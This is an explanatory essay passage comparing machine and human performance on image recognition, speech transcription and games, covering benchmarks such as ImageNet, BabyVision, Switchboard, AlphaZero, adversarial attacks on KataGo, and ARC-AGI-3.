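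Five years later, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reported a fairer comparison, in which five people were trained for the task and every correct label for a photograph was accepted, not just the official one. Only the newest models of 2020 equalled the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects, excluding living things, the best person still scored about four percentage points higher than the best model.

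### New photographs of the same things

A high score on ImageNet is useful only if it carries over to other photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, and had online workers check them in the same way. For most models, first-guess accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original. One of the best models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

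Recht and colleagues concluded that programs scored lower on the new photographs because these were slightly harder. There was also some reason to suspect that researchers had tuned their programs to the old test over the years. In 2015 the contest's organisers barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year because its team had submitted about 200 sets of trial answers, far more than the rules allowed. But if tuning were the main cause of the lower scores, the newest programs should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

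*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop in accuracy to how the new set was built. Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the two sets by the share of workers who agreed with each photograph's label. With only a few workers per photograph, some unclear pictures get a high share by luck, so the new set came out harder than intended. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. That mostly answers the charge that scores in the old contest were an artefact, but the networks still did worse on the new photographs, while Shankar's five people were equally accurate on both sets. The new photographs may therefore have been harder, but not by enough to affect a trained person's accuracy.

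A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. The shift in ImageNetV2 was very small. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately created a large one in *ObjectNet*. Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. Barbu's team paid thousands of people to photograph objects at home and told them how to turn the object, where to hold the camera and which room to use. The team collected 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping categories, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Ali Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction* that many photographs also contained other objects, which a model might name instead. Borji recovered part of the loss by cropping the photographs to the intended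 object, but a large drop remained.

### Cats with the skin of elephants

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the surface style of another to make images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and networks sorted each image into one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose the shape 22% of the time and the texture 78%.

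The network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Training doesn't get rid of shortcuts because it rewards correct answers, whatever cue produces them. Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of cows, 475 of them on grass, and 500 pictures of other animals, 25 of them on grass. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass is right 950 times out of 1,000, so training does little to make it learn what a cow looks like. A new test from the same collection would give 95% again, and the problem would become clear only with different pictures, such as cows on a beach.

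As with chess, a high score is therefore stronger evidence of broader ability in a person than in a machine. Someone who can name 95% of the animals in a set of photographs can almost certainly also name a cow on a beach.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference for texture came from the training data and not from convolution itself. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The same kind of network, trained on these images, classified images by shape 81% of the time.

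Later models did much better on all three tests. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained at OpenAI on 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar. To label a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a chair" and picks the closest. CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet both got 76.2% of ImageNet right, but CLIP scored higher on ImageNetV2 (70.1% to 64.3%) and much higher on ObjectNet (72.3% to 32.6%).

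The texture bias shrank as well. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a Google model that went by shape 87% of the time. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 99% for Imagen, which Google had built to generate pictures.

So it was wrong to treat these weaknesses as permanent limits of neural networks. Much of the improvement most likely came from broader training data, which contains more cows on beaches, so a cow on a beach is no longer much of a shift from that data. CLIP's scores show that fewer photographs are unfamiliar to it, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on images unlike any it was trained on.

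### General-purpose models on children's puzzles

By 2026 most attention had moved to general-purpose models, which accept pictures along with text and answer questions about them. These models typically cut a picture into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, which they process much like a word. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes training on a mix of about 15 trillion of these word and picture units.

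These models could interpret charts and university-level diagrams, but they did badly on puzzles from children's books. In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues collected 388 such questions in *Baby Vision*. Some involve finding which of several tangled lines leads from an apple core to its bin, and others involve counting the blocks in a pile. Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. No model got more than about a fifth of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them.

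Chen and colleagues also compared models with children aged 3 to 12 and concluded that Gemini was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. The children came from a single school and answered only 20 of the questions, so this estimate is rougher than the one for adults. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an even weaker human baseline because it tested only three children. They scored 95.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 67.3.

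*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found a similar result for one skill. It compared models with 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Two of the commercial models answered every arithmetic and fraction question in the comparison correctly, but all the models did about as well as guessing at mental rotation, which means deciding which of two shapes is a turned copy of another and which is its mirror image. The researchers had shrunk the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the length of the models' answers. This may have lowered the models' scores, though probably not enough to explain why they did no better than guessing.

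Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they translate pictures into words. A person can follow a line by eye, but a model describes the line in its written reasoning ("curves down and forms the outermost path") and loses track of it where it crosses another. This explanation fits the mistakes the researchers show, but their experiment with image generators gives it little support. They asked these models to draw the answer on the picture, which should avoid the translation. The best one succeeded on 18.3% of the questions and solved no mazes. The image generators' question set differed from the one given to the other models, so this result does not refute the explanation, but translation into words is probably not the only problem.

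### A gap that closes and opens again

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly. By November 2026 developers had reportedly reached 82.0% without tools, and 95.4% when the model could write and run Python programs. The higher figure is slightly above the adults' score, but it measures a different skill, because a short program can follow a line pixel by pixel or try every route through a maze, much as Deep Blue tried moves. That is fine if the goal is to solve the maze, but the 82.0% is better evidence of the model's own perception, and it is still 12 points below the adults' score.

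*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest assessment of computer vision as of September 2026. It tests six general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on every task in the table.

| Task, with scores from Rasheed and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
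| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Telling very similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a three-dimensional scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

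Recognition is surprisingly at the bottom of the table eleven years after Microsoft's announcement. The main reason is that Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks on which models still had room to improve, so "recognition" here means unusually hard recognition. That preference does not explain their results on precision as easily. GPT-6 Astra beat a specialised program at finding objects in crowded pictures, but when it reconstructed a scene's three-dimensional shape from several pictures, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised program. When asked to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, Astra, working with an image generator, turned four pins into five. The best model has reportedly equalled the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2, another test of spatial understanding.

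In October 2026 a new test again showed a large gap between people and models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests understanding of things that a picture or video implies but does not show, such as why a man stops running after a bus, or whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Twenty people got 93.1% of the 522 tasks right and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. Without the pictures Astra scored only 6.6%, so it could not have relied on the wording of the questions alone. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that helped make the test, has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, which is too close to Astra's score to show that Argon is better.

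The human score is high partly because of how the tasks were selected. The researchers discarded 85% of the tasks they had commissioned, many because reviewers didn't unanimously agree on the answer, and people naturally do well on questions that other people agree about. But that does not explain why the models do badly on them. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as its size or the direction it faced. Another 41% were failures to infer what was hidden, and only 5% were errors of logic. Tools that let a model crop and enlarge the picture raised the best score to 59.3% on a subset of 388 tasks. The tools corrected many errors caused by overlooked details, but hardly any in which a model assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were lined up in space.

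One response to this cycle is that the older tests never measured seeing. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) makes this argument about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. It argues that developers cram for the test, and that rising scores show only that models have got better at the kinds of questions it contains. Developers could also cram for BabyVision. Its creators collected 1,400 further examples for training, and other companies could do the same.

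But the new test provides evidence against the strong form of this argument. Its questions were newly written, so developers could not have trained earlier models on them, yet three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 23.5%, 30.5% and 44.6%. The improvements between versions were general enough to help with unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar pictures. They may have come partly from practice on similar puzzles, but we normally call it learning when practice carries over to new puzzles.

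The reopening of the gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers look for tasks that models fail, and a test on which models already match people would hardly be worth publishing. New tests will therefore show large gaps for as long as anyone can think of such tasks, even if models are improving at everything. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* observes that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to be challenging for years. It would be a significant change if test-makers could no longer find simple visual questions that adults answer easily and models don't. In October 2026 they still could, and the gap they found was 38 points even after Gemini's improvement. Models' ability to see is real and growing, but it's patchier than a person's, and a high score on one test is still a poor guide to the score on the next.

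### Vision as a route to general intelligence

Most of this work treats vision as a skill to add to a model that has learned mainly from text. Kataoka and colleagues consider whether vision could instead be the foundation. Their idea resembles Turing's suggestion of giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English, but it leaves out the language teaching. They point out that advanced eyes are about half a billion years old, that human language is very recent, and that animals behave intelligently without it. Pictures also contain much information that nobody has written down, such as how a particular pushchair folds or how dough gives way under a rolling pin.

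Robert Geirhos, who ran the texture experiments, makes the most concrete proposal, which is to train models to generate video. He thinks classifiers learn shortcuts because naming things is too easy a task. A network that has to generate a video of a cow can't rely on the grass alone, because it also has to get the animal, the light and the shadows right. Language models acquired many abilities by learning to predict text, and Geirhos expects the same of models that learn to generate video. Google's Veo 3, which was built for entertainment, can already outline objects, sharpen pictures and solve some mazes without specific training for these tasks. Imagen's 99% score on the cat and elephant pictures is further evidence for his view.

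Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu reply in the same paper that a convincing video of a falling cup shows that the model has learned what falling cups look like, but not that it represents mass or friction, which matters when someone wants to know what would happen if the cup were heavier. Zhuang Liu believes in larger models but guesses that some kinds of visual intelligence may need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computation and data processing as language models did. Text is human experience that people have already compressed, while a video is mostly detail that doesn't matter.

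Animals show that some intelligence doesn't need language, but not that vision alone can produce it, because they also move about and touch things. Yilun Du, another contributor, cites a classic experiment in which pairs of kittens saw nearly the same things, but only the kittens whose own movements controlled what they saw developed normal visual behaviour. People who have been blind from birth have general intelligence, so vision can't be necessary for it, though it could still be a good route for machines.

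Kataoka and colleagues think it may be premature to ask whether vision has become a path to general intelligence. They first want to find out whether intelligence can arise from visual experience at all. The evidence they would accept includes a system that keeps learning after its initial training and acts reliably in unfamiliar places.

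## Speech recognition: matching transcribers and understanding speech

Speech recognition has a narrower goal than the general visual intelligence that Kataoka and colleagues hope for, because a recogniser has to transcribe words but doesn't have to understand them. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their recogniser had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations, which are especially hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and mumble.

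### Likely sounds and likely sentences

Given a recording A, a classical recogniser looks for the most probable sequence of words W. By Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, this is the W with the largest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

The first factor is the probability that anyone would say these words. A language model, the ancestor of today's chatbots, estimates it after learning from text which words tend to follow others. The second factor is the probability that these words would produce this sound. An acoustic model estimates it after learning from recordings with transcripts.

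Suppose a recording could be either "we saw a great ape" or "we saw a grey tape". The acoustic model scores "grey tape" slightly higher, 0.6 against 0.4. (Real values are tiny, but only their ratio matters.) The language model gives "great ape" a probability of 30 in a billion and "grey tape" 2 in a billion. Multiplying the two scores gives 12 billionths for "great ape" and 1.2 billionths for "grey tape", so the recogniser writes "great ape". The only information about apes it needs is how often the word "ape" appears near other words.

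Microsoft's system still worked this way. Its first pass produced lists of up to 500 candidate transcripts, which neural networks then rescored (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*).

Most advanced recognisers now use a single "end-to-end" network instead of two models. The best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, compared with about 2,000 hours for Microsoft's earlier acoustic models. Whisper produces its transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on both the sound and the text so far. A single network is simpler to build, but it is harder to tell whether a mistake came from how it processed the sound or from the language patterns it learned.

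### Counting wrong words

The usual score is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the transcript with a reference transcript and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says, "The doctor said that you should not take these tablets with the blood thinner that you were given last week." A recogniser that misses only "not" in this 20-word sentence has an error rate of 5%, but its transcript could put the patient in hospital. Another recogniser writes, "Doctor said you should not take those tablets with the blood thinner you were given last week." It has deleted three words and substituted one, so its error rate is 20%, but the advice is intact.

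### The dispute over the human score

The telephone test has two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the error rate on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015.

To measure how accurately people transcribe speech, Microsoft added the test recordings to a transcription company's weekly workload without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. The resulting human error rate seemed too high to IBM, so it ran its own test, which Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*.

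| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400, which is not statistically significant. IBM concluded that machines had not reached parity on Switchboard and called parity on CallHome "a distant dream."

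IBM and Microsoft measured human error under different conditions. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) explains that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, had good track records and could hear the whole conversation. Three of them worked independently, a fourth checked their work, and IBM reported the score of the transcriber who did best on the test. Microsoft's transcribers heard isolated snippets, as the machine did. Context probably helps most with conversations between family members, who leave a lot unsaid, and this may be why the two human scores differ so much on CallHome.

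So Microsoft had matched routine paid work but not the best work people can do. In August 2017, Xiong, Wu and colleagues reported in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* that their system had a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. They accepted that human performance varies with effort. The journal version of Microsoft's 2016 paper also had a more modest title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

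IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Microsoft's system did make fewer errors on those speakers (5.9%) than on the other four (7.5%). But Stolcke and Droppo found almost the same difference for the human transcribers (6.0% and 7.7%), who had not trained on any of the speakers. The other four were apparently just harder to understand, though four speakers is a small sample.

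By 2022 there was little doubt that machines could match paid transcribers on Switchboard. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts and made the scoring rules fairer. These changes cut the measured error rate of IBM's newest research system from 4.6% to 2.3%, so about half of the errors counted against it had come from the test. The best two paid human services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. IBM's system received the calls already cut into utterances, an advantage that lowered the commercial recognisers' error rates by at most 1.4 points, less than IBM's 2-point lead over the better human service. Microsoft's commercial recogniser scored 4.5% at about three cents a minute, while the two human services charged $1.25 and $2.75.

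One difference between people and machines in the earlier test involved understanding. On Switchboard, Microsoft's 2016 system transcribed "uh" or "um" as an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times, while the human transcribers did so only 4 times. The sounds are similar, but people say "uh" to make a listener wait and "uh-huh" to encourage a speaker to go on. Otherwise the mistakes were very similar. When Stolcke and Droppo showed pairs of faulty transcripts to visitors at a speech conference, the visitors picked out the human one in 53% of 353 trials, not significantly better than guessing.

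### Dialects

A speech recogniser can score well on Switchboard and still transcribe some Americans poorly. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matching the recordings by age, gender and length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate passed 50%, which might make a transcript useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

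Koenecke's team used the two-factor design to look for the cause. They could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tried public ones such as GPT-2. These models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', which suggested that vocabulary and grammar were not the main problem. The team also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. The problem therefore seemed to be mostly in the acoustic models, probably because they had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers.

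The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may have contributed to the gap. But the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used the fewest features of African American English, had a median error rate of 20%, close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. That points to dialect rather than regional accent, although only 13 people came from Rochester.

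*Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 were still less accurate on minority varieties of English than on standard accents. Mojarad and Tang (2026) report in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that the comparison covered 16 systems and eight collections of recordings, and that the gap was not reliably shrinking.

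Mojarad and Tang ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers to measure the effect of two features of their dialect, one of pronunciation (dropping the last consonant of a word like "test") and one of grammar (leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy"). Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than dropping the consonant did. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two features did not consistently shrink.

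This is compatible with the 2020 finding that pronunciation was the main problem. In the recordings that Koenecke's team analysed closely, features of pronunciation were seven times as common as features of grammar, so a missing verb can cause more errors each time it occurs and still account for fewer errors in total.

### Text that nobody spoke

End-to-end recognisers also make mistakes that are hard to spot because the transcript reads well. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The speakers either had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, or belonged to a comparison group. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for mixing softened butter in a large bowl. The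 researchers classed 38% of the faulty transcripts as harmful, for example because they contained violence or an invented illness.

The researchers found these cases by transcribing everything twice and looking for differences, so they missed any invented text that was the same both times. Recordings with long pauses were more likely to produce invented text, which may be why it was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). During a pause, Whisper has little sound to transcribe but can still predict the next words from the text so far. Some invented phrases, such as "Thank you for watching!", seem to come from online videos.

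OpenAI's updates helped, and in December 2023 only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused the problem still did. None of the 187 caused it in recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was too generous to the competitors, because the team had selected only recordings on which Whisper had failed.

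Later tests on audio without speech, where the correct transcript is blank, suggest that the problem is more general. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), named for whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, found that three recent recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of these files. A new model that learned to recognise when the signal was uncertain produced text for only 4.5%.

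Whisper is still widely used. How often it invents text from audio without speech depends heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a rate of 40.3% for the large version, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% on their own recordings in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They cut this to 27.3%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech, by adjusting the network's internal signals as it ran. A recogniser left running in a quiet consulting room may therefore add invented text to the record, though these figures don't show how often ordinary transcripts contain it.

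### Noise and several speakers

Machines used to handle background noise much worse than people did. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016) lists results from 2015 in which a machine beat people on sentences read aloud from a newspaper, with an error rate of 5.0% against their 8.1%. On noisy recordings, however, the machine's error rate was 21.8% and the people's was 11.8%. These results predate Whisper by seven years, so they don't show how today's systems compare with human listeners.

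Speech recognisers still made many errors on conversations in patients' homes in 2024. *Decoding disparities* compared four recognisers on recordings of nurses talking with patients. The median error rate was 39% for Amazon's general recogniser and 84% for Whisper, far worse than anything on Switchboard. Not all of the errors were misheard words. When people talked quickly or over each other, Amazon's recogniser often got the words right but assigned them to the wrong person, which the scoring counted as an error. Its error rate was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than eleven. Errors on short utterances matter in medicine because the utterance may be a patient's "no" to a question about chest pain.

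### From transcripts to conversation

The simplest way to build a machine that converses is to pass a speech recogniser's transcript to a general-purpose model and have a speech synthesiser read out the reply. The model can answer questions about what someone said, and it may detect that a sentence makes no sense and infer what the speaker meant. But it doesn't receive the speaker's tone of voice, and if the recogniser drops the word "not", the remaining sentence may still make sense.

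Other models take in sound directly and reply in sound. OpenAI's GPT-4o, introduced in May 2024, was an early example. Such models can in principle use a hesitation or a sarcastic tone that a transcript leaves out, but models that take in sound directly can still invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* also tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and found that the model produced text for 35.5% of the files without speech.

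Speech recognition, like chess, turned out not to require of a machine the understanding that goes with the skill in people. Microsoft's 2017 system matched good transcribers on Switchboard but could not have answered questions about the calls. Machines that could answer such questions came several years later and learned to do so mainly from text.

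## Game playing: mastering one game and learning an unfamiliar one

Microsoft's recogniser could transcribe a conversation without understanding it, and a program can win a game without much of the knowledge a human winner would have. Researchers can investigate this more easily in games than in speech, because they can move an object on the screen, introduce an opponent with a strange strategy, or give the program an unfamiliar game. For a long time, though, they mostly counted wins. Deep Blue won by searching an enormous number of positions and judging them with a scoring rule that people had written. DeepMind's Go programs learned how to judge positions and which moves were worth searching.

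### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, far more than a chess player, and nobody had written a good rule for scoring Go positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how the program AlphaGo dealt with both problems. AlphaGo's policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and its value network estimates who will win from that position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

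AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, merges the two networks into one and uses no human games. To choose a move, it runs hundreds of simulations, each usually adding one position to a search tree.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that its selection rule prefers until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The network estimates the value of this position and gives each legal move there a probability.
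3. The program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path, and raises each move's visit count by one.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. (In training it sometimes picks another, for variety.)

The selection rule prefers the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

*Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, and *P* is the probability the network gave the move. *n* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *N* is the number that have tried any move from this position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but relatively few simulations have tried. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second term.

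Suppose there are three legal moves, *c* is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. *Q* ranges from 0 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win.

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.70 |

Move C looks bad, but the search has tried it only once, so C gets the next simulation. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.1, C's average drops to 0.15 and its total to about 0.49, and the simulation after that goes to B.

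The search can therefore change the network's initial choice of move, but it needs time to do so. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it had calculated a human would choose with a probability of about one in 10,000, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated equally unlikely.

AlphaZero trains on games it plays against itself. For each position, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves and, once the game ends, who won. If a move received 600 of 800 visits, training pushes the network's probability for that move toward 75%, and it pushes the network's predicted result for the position toward the actual result. The search plays better than the network would on its own, so the network improves by learning to match the search, and a better network then improves the next search.

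In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero's success with better judgement and much less search partly answers McCarthy's complaint that chess programs had become racing fruit flies, though it still examined far more positions than a human player does.

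### What a game supplies

AlphaZero depends on exact rules, a clear score and a perfect simulator, which few tasks outside games offer. With the simulator, it can practise as fast as its computers can run. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games.

Later programs showed that the exact rules and a fully visible board were not essential. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search did not need the rules. AlphaStar, from the same year, reached the top league of human players in *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. Both programs still practised on the real game for far longer than any person could. Each AlphaStar agent got the equivalent of up to 200 years of play.

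DeepMind used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, which is evidence that the method carries over to similar tasks. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so "general" describes the algorithm rather than the trained networks. The chess network cannot play Go, and nothing it learned shortens the training for Go.

### Atari agents and the moved paddle

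Atari video games looked like a better test of breadth, because there are dozens of them and they are varied. In 2015 DeepMind published a single learning program that played 49 Atari games, receiving only the screen image and the score. A fresh copy was trained for each game, on about 38 days of play. In 29 of the games, the program scored more than three quarters as much as a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. By 2020 its successor, Agent57, had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard collection, though it needed about 78 billion frames, or 41 years of continuous play, to do so in the skiing game.

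In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned much faster. Its median score on 26 Atari games was above the human one after only two hours of play in each. It is less clear what such agents have learned.

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a standard agent on a version of *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then moved the paddle slightly up the screen, a change a person would hardly notice. The agent averaged 0.6 points, and only 11.1 when the researchers also gave it the objects' positions. Their own program, which learned explicit rules about how objects move and collide, scored 41.4. When they put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen, the standard agent scored 9.6 and their program 35.2. The standard agent's scores varied widely between games, and the researchers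 had an interest in making it look bad, but the differences are large.

*Pong*, a simple table tennis game, shows how this can happen. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching that paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents did this, and that they played badly once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. More practice doesn't remove this shortcut, which is the same kind as recognising a cow by the grass.

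### A strange way to beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether a program could play Go as strongly as AlphaZero without getting past this stage, or whether a weak understanding of the game would make it lose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they targeted KataGo, a freely available program that builds on AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any person.

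Researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of the games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

The adversary beats KataGo by setting up a small group of stones and letting KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it is too late to save it. Human players of moderate skill would see the danger. The adversary does not play well enough to beat ordinary amateurs, even though KataGo beats every other opponent.

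People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. He is far too weak to beat KataGo by playing normally.

Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training, and the original attack mostly stopped working. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against three defences. The adversaries won 91% of their games against the repaired KataGo, 81% against a version that the team had hardened in repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The last result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design was the whole problem.

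The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion to look for a weakness. A human champion may have one too. But a champion who lost to the ring would be careful about rings in the next game, whereas KataGo kept losing the same way because its weights don't change while it plays. Mastery of one game is weak evidence of how quickly a machine can learn something new. Researchers later used a different kind of test to measure that.

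### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It is a set of 135 small games that the foundation's studio invented. Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and in these games the player has to acquire the skill during the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key, but they rely on ideas nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and that things fall. Each game has several levels, and the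 later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers rejected any level, except the introductory one, that a player pressing keys at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way round and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner. The task is easy once the player knows the rules, but the player must discover what the bucket does and that the goal is to copy the pattern.

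### The human baseline and the score

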